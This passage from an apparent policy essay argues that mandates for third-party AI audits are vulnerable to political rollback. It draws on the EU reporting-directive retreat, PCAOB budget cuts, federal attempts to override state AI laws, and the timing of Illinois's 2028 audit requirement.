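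The EU's retreat was faster. A 2022 directive would have required about 50,000 companies to report on their environmental and social effects and to get outside assurance of each report. The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and companies complained about the cost. In February 2025 the Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered. Legislators delayed the start for most companies that had not yet reported. That December they agreed to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. They also dropped a plan that could have raised the required assurance from limited to reasonable.

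Both mandates had the defenders that the durability argument predicts, but the defenders lost. Clients would also prefer not to pay for required audits, and when they are numerous or powerful, they can lobby harder than the auditors. AI auditors would be especially weak, since an evaluator with a few dozen staff would be lobbying against companies as large as Alphabet.

Most of the companies that escaped these two mandates had never had the audit in question. It is easier to postpone or cancel an audit requirement before anyone has complied with it, when auditors lose only work they had hoped to get, than to end one whose audits investors already use.

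### The accounting board after 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, and given its duties to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause didn't belong in such a bill, and senators dropped it.

The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's chairman. Her eventual replacement was Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, and the SEC appointed three other new members. Turnover after a change of administration is nothing new, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* points out. The cuts to its budget were more unusual:

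| Year | Board's budget |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $384.7 million |
| 2025 | $399.7 million |
| 2026 | $362.1 million |
| 2027 | $350 million, if the SEC approves |

The first three figures come from Ho (2025), *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move Following SEC*, and the last from Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The PCAOB also planned to cut 47 jobs, leaving 817, and to charge companies and brokers 18% less in fees (Accounting Today, *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*). In August 2026 it was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Under its new strategy, it will focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, much as bank examiners now focus on material harm.

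Inspections could change the most, since the chair plans for inspectors to read fewer individual files. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argued that inspection staff could and should shrink further if that happened.

However, a smaller, better organised overseer might catch as much as before, though it is too early to tell. In August 2026 the SEC created an enforcement unit whose work includes the quality and independence of audits (Mondaq, *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies*, 2026). The unit has no new powers, but it brings together specialists who used to work in scattered offices. In November the accounting board split its own enforcement staff into five specialist units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

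Listed companies must still have an audit every year, and the same firms still do them, but an auditor's file is now less likely to be reread later. If a similar body oversaw AI auditors and stopped rereading individual files, an auditor who didn't report that a cyber test was missing would be less likely to be caught.

Placing an "auditor of auditors" outside government, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would not by itself prevent this. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation that companies fund through fees, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and that control was enough for it to happen there.

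### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State laws face a different threat because Congress can override them, though so far it hasn't. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to do so over the past year came from the executive branch, and none was a statute. The same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also mentions an earlier Senate vote.

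| Date | Step | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senators vote 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | None |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a Justice Department task force to sue states, and bars states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds | Pressure, but no repeal |
| March 2026 | The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without Congress |
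| June 2026 | A House draft proposes a three-year override | None; 203 state lawmakers object |
| July 2026 | The FTC seeks comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | None unless courts agree |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in three areas, including audits | None unless it passes |
| November 2026 | Representative Trahan proposes letting stricter state laws stand | None unless it passes |

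Two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek those comments. Congress had designed the commission to have five members drawn from both parties, but after Trump's dismissals the only commissioners left were two Republicans.

The pressure has worked without any court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still pending. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate leader, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason, but the bill died sooner than a court could have blocked it.

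The November elections changed the outlook by giving Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats still lack the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome a veto. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, but its Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that an industry representative at a December panel expected some federal movement, but neither a state legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. State laws will probably remain the only binding American rules on frontier developers for most of 2027.

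### The Illinois audit before 2028

Several recent AI arrangements depend on one person's continued support. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force himself, so he or his successor can dissolve it. The White House accord has no legal force. In California, Governor Newsom's order brought forward the deadlines for designating and registering auditors. His successor could withdraw the order in January, but the laws themselves would remain.

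The Illinois audit requirement is less vulnerable to a change of government because it is in a statute and needs no agency or annual budget. Similar laws are also easier to pass in states that distrust government, since they don't require an agency. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to require them without expanding government.

The audit mandate's weakness is its start date. Developers don't have to hire their first auditors until 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed the act. Until then no auditor earns anything from the mandate, so the firms expected to defend it hardly exist. The histories of the Sarbanes-Oxley and EU mandates suggest that audits are easiest to postpone or narrow during this period. If legislators do neither, the first reports may appear around the time a new president takes office in January 2029.

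Congress could also intervene before then. The original FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits, and lawyers could argue over whether a duty enacted in 2026 but starting in 2028 counts as new. Trahan's version would let the Illinois audit survive if it were stricter than the federal one. However, she has not published the full text, and it isn't clear who would compare the two audits.

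No later government can weaken the body that checks Illinois's auditors, because the act didn't create one.
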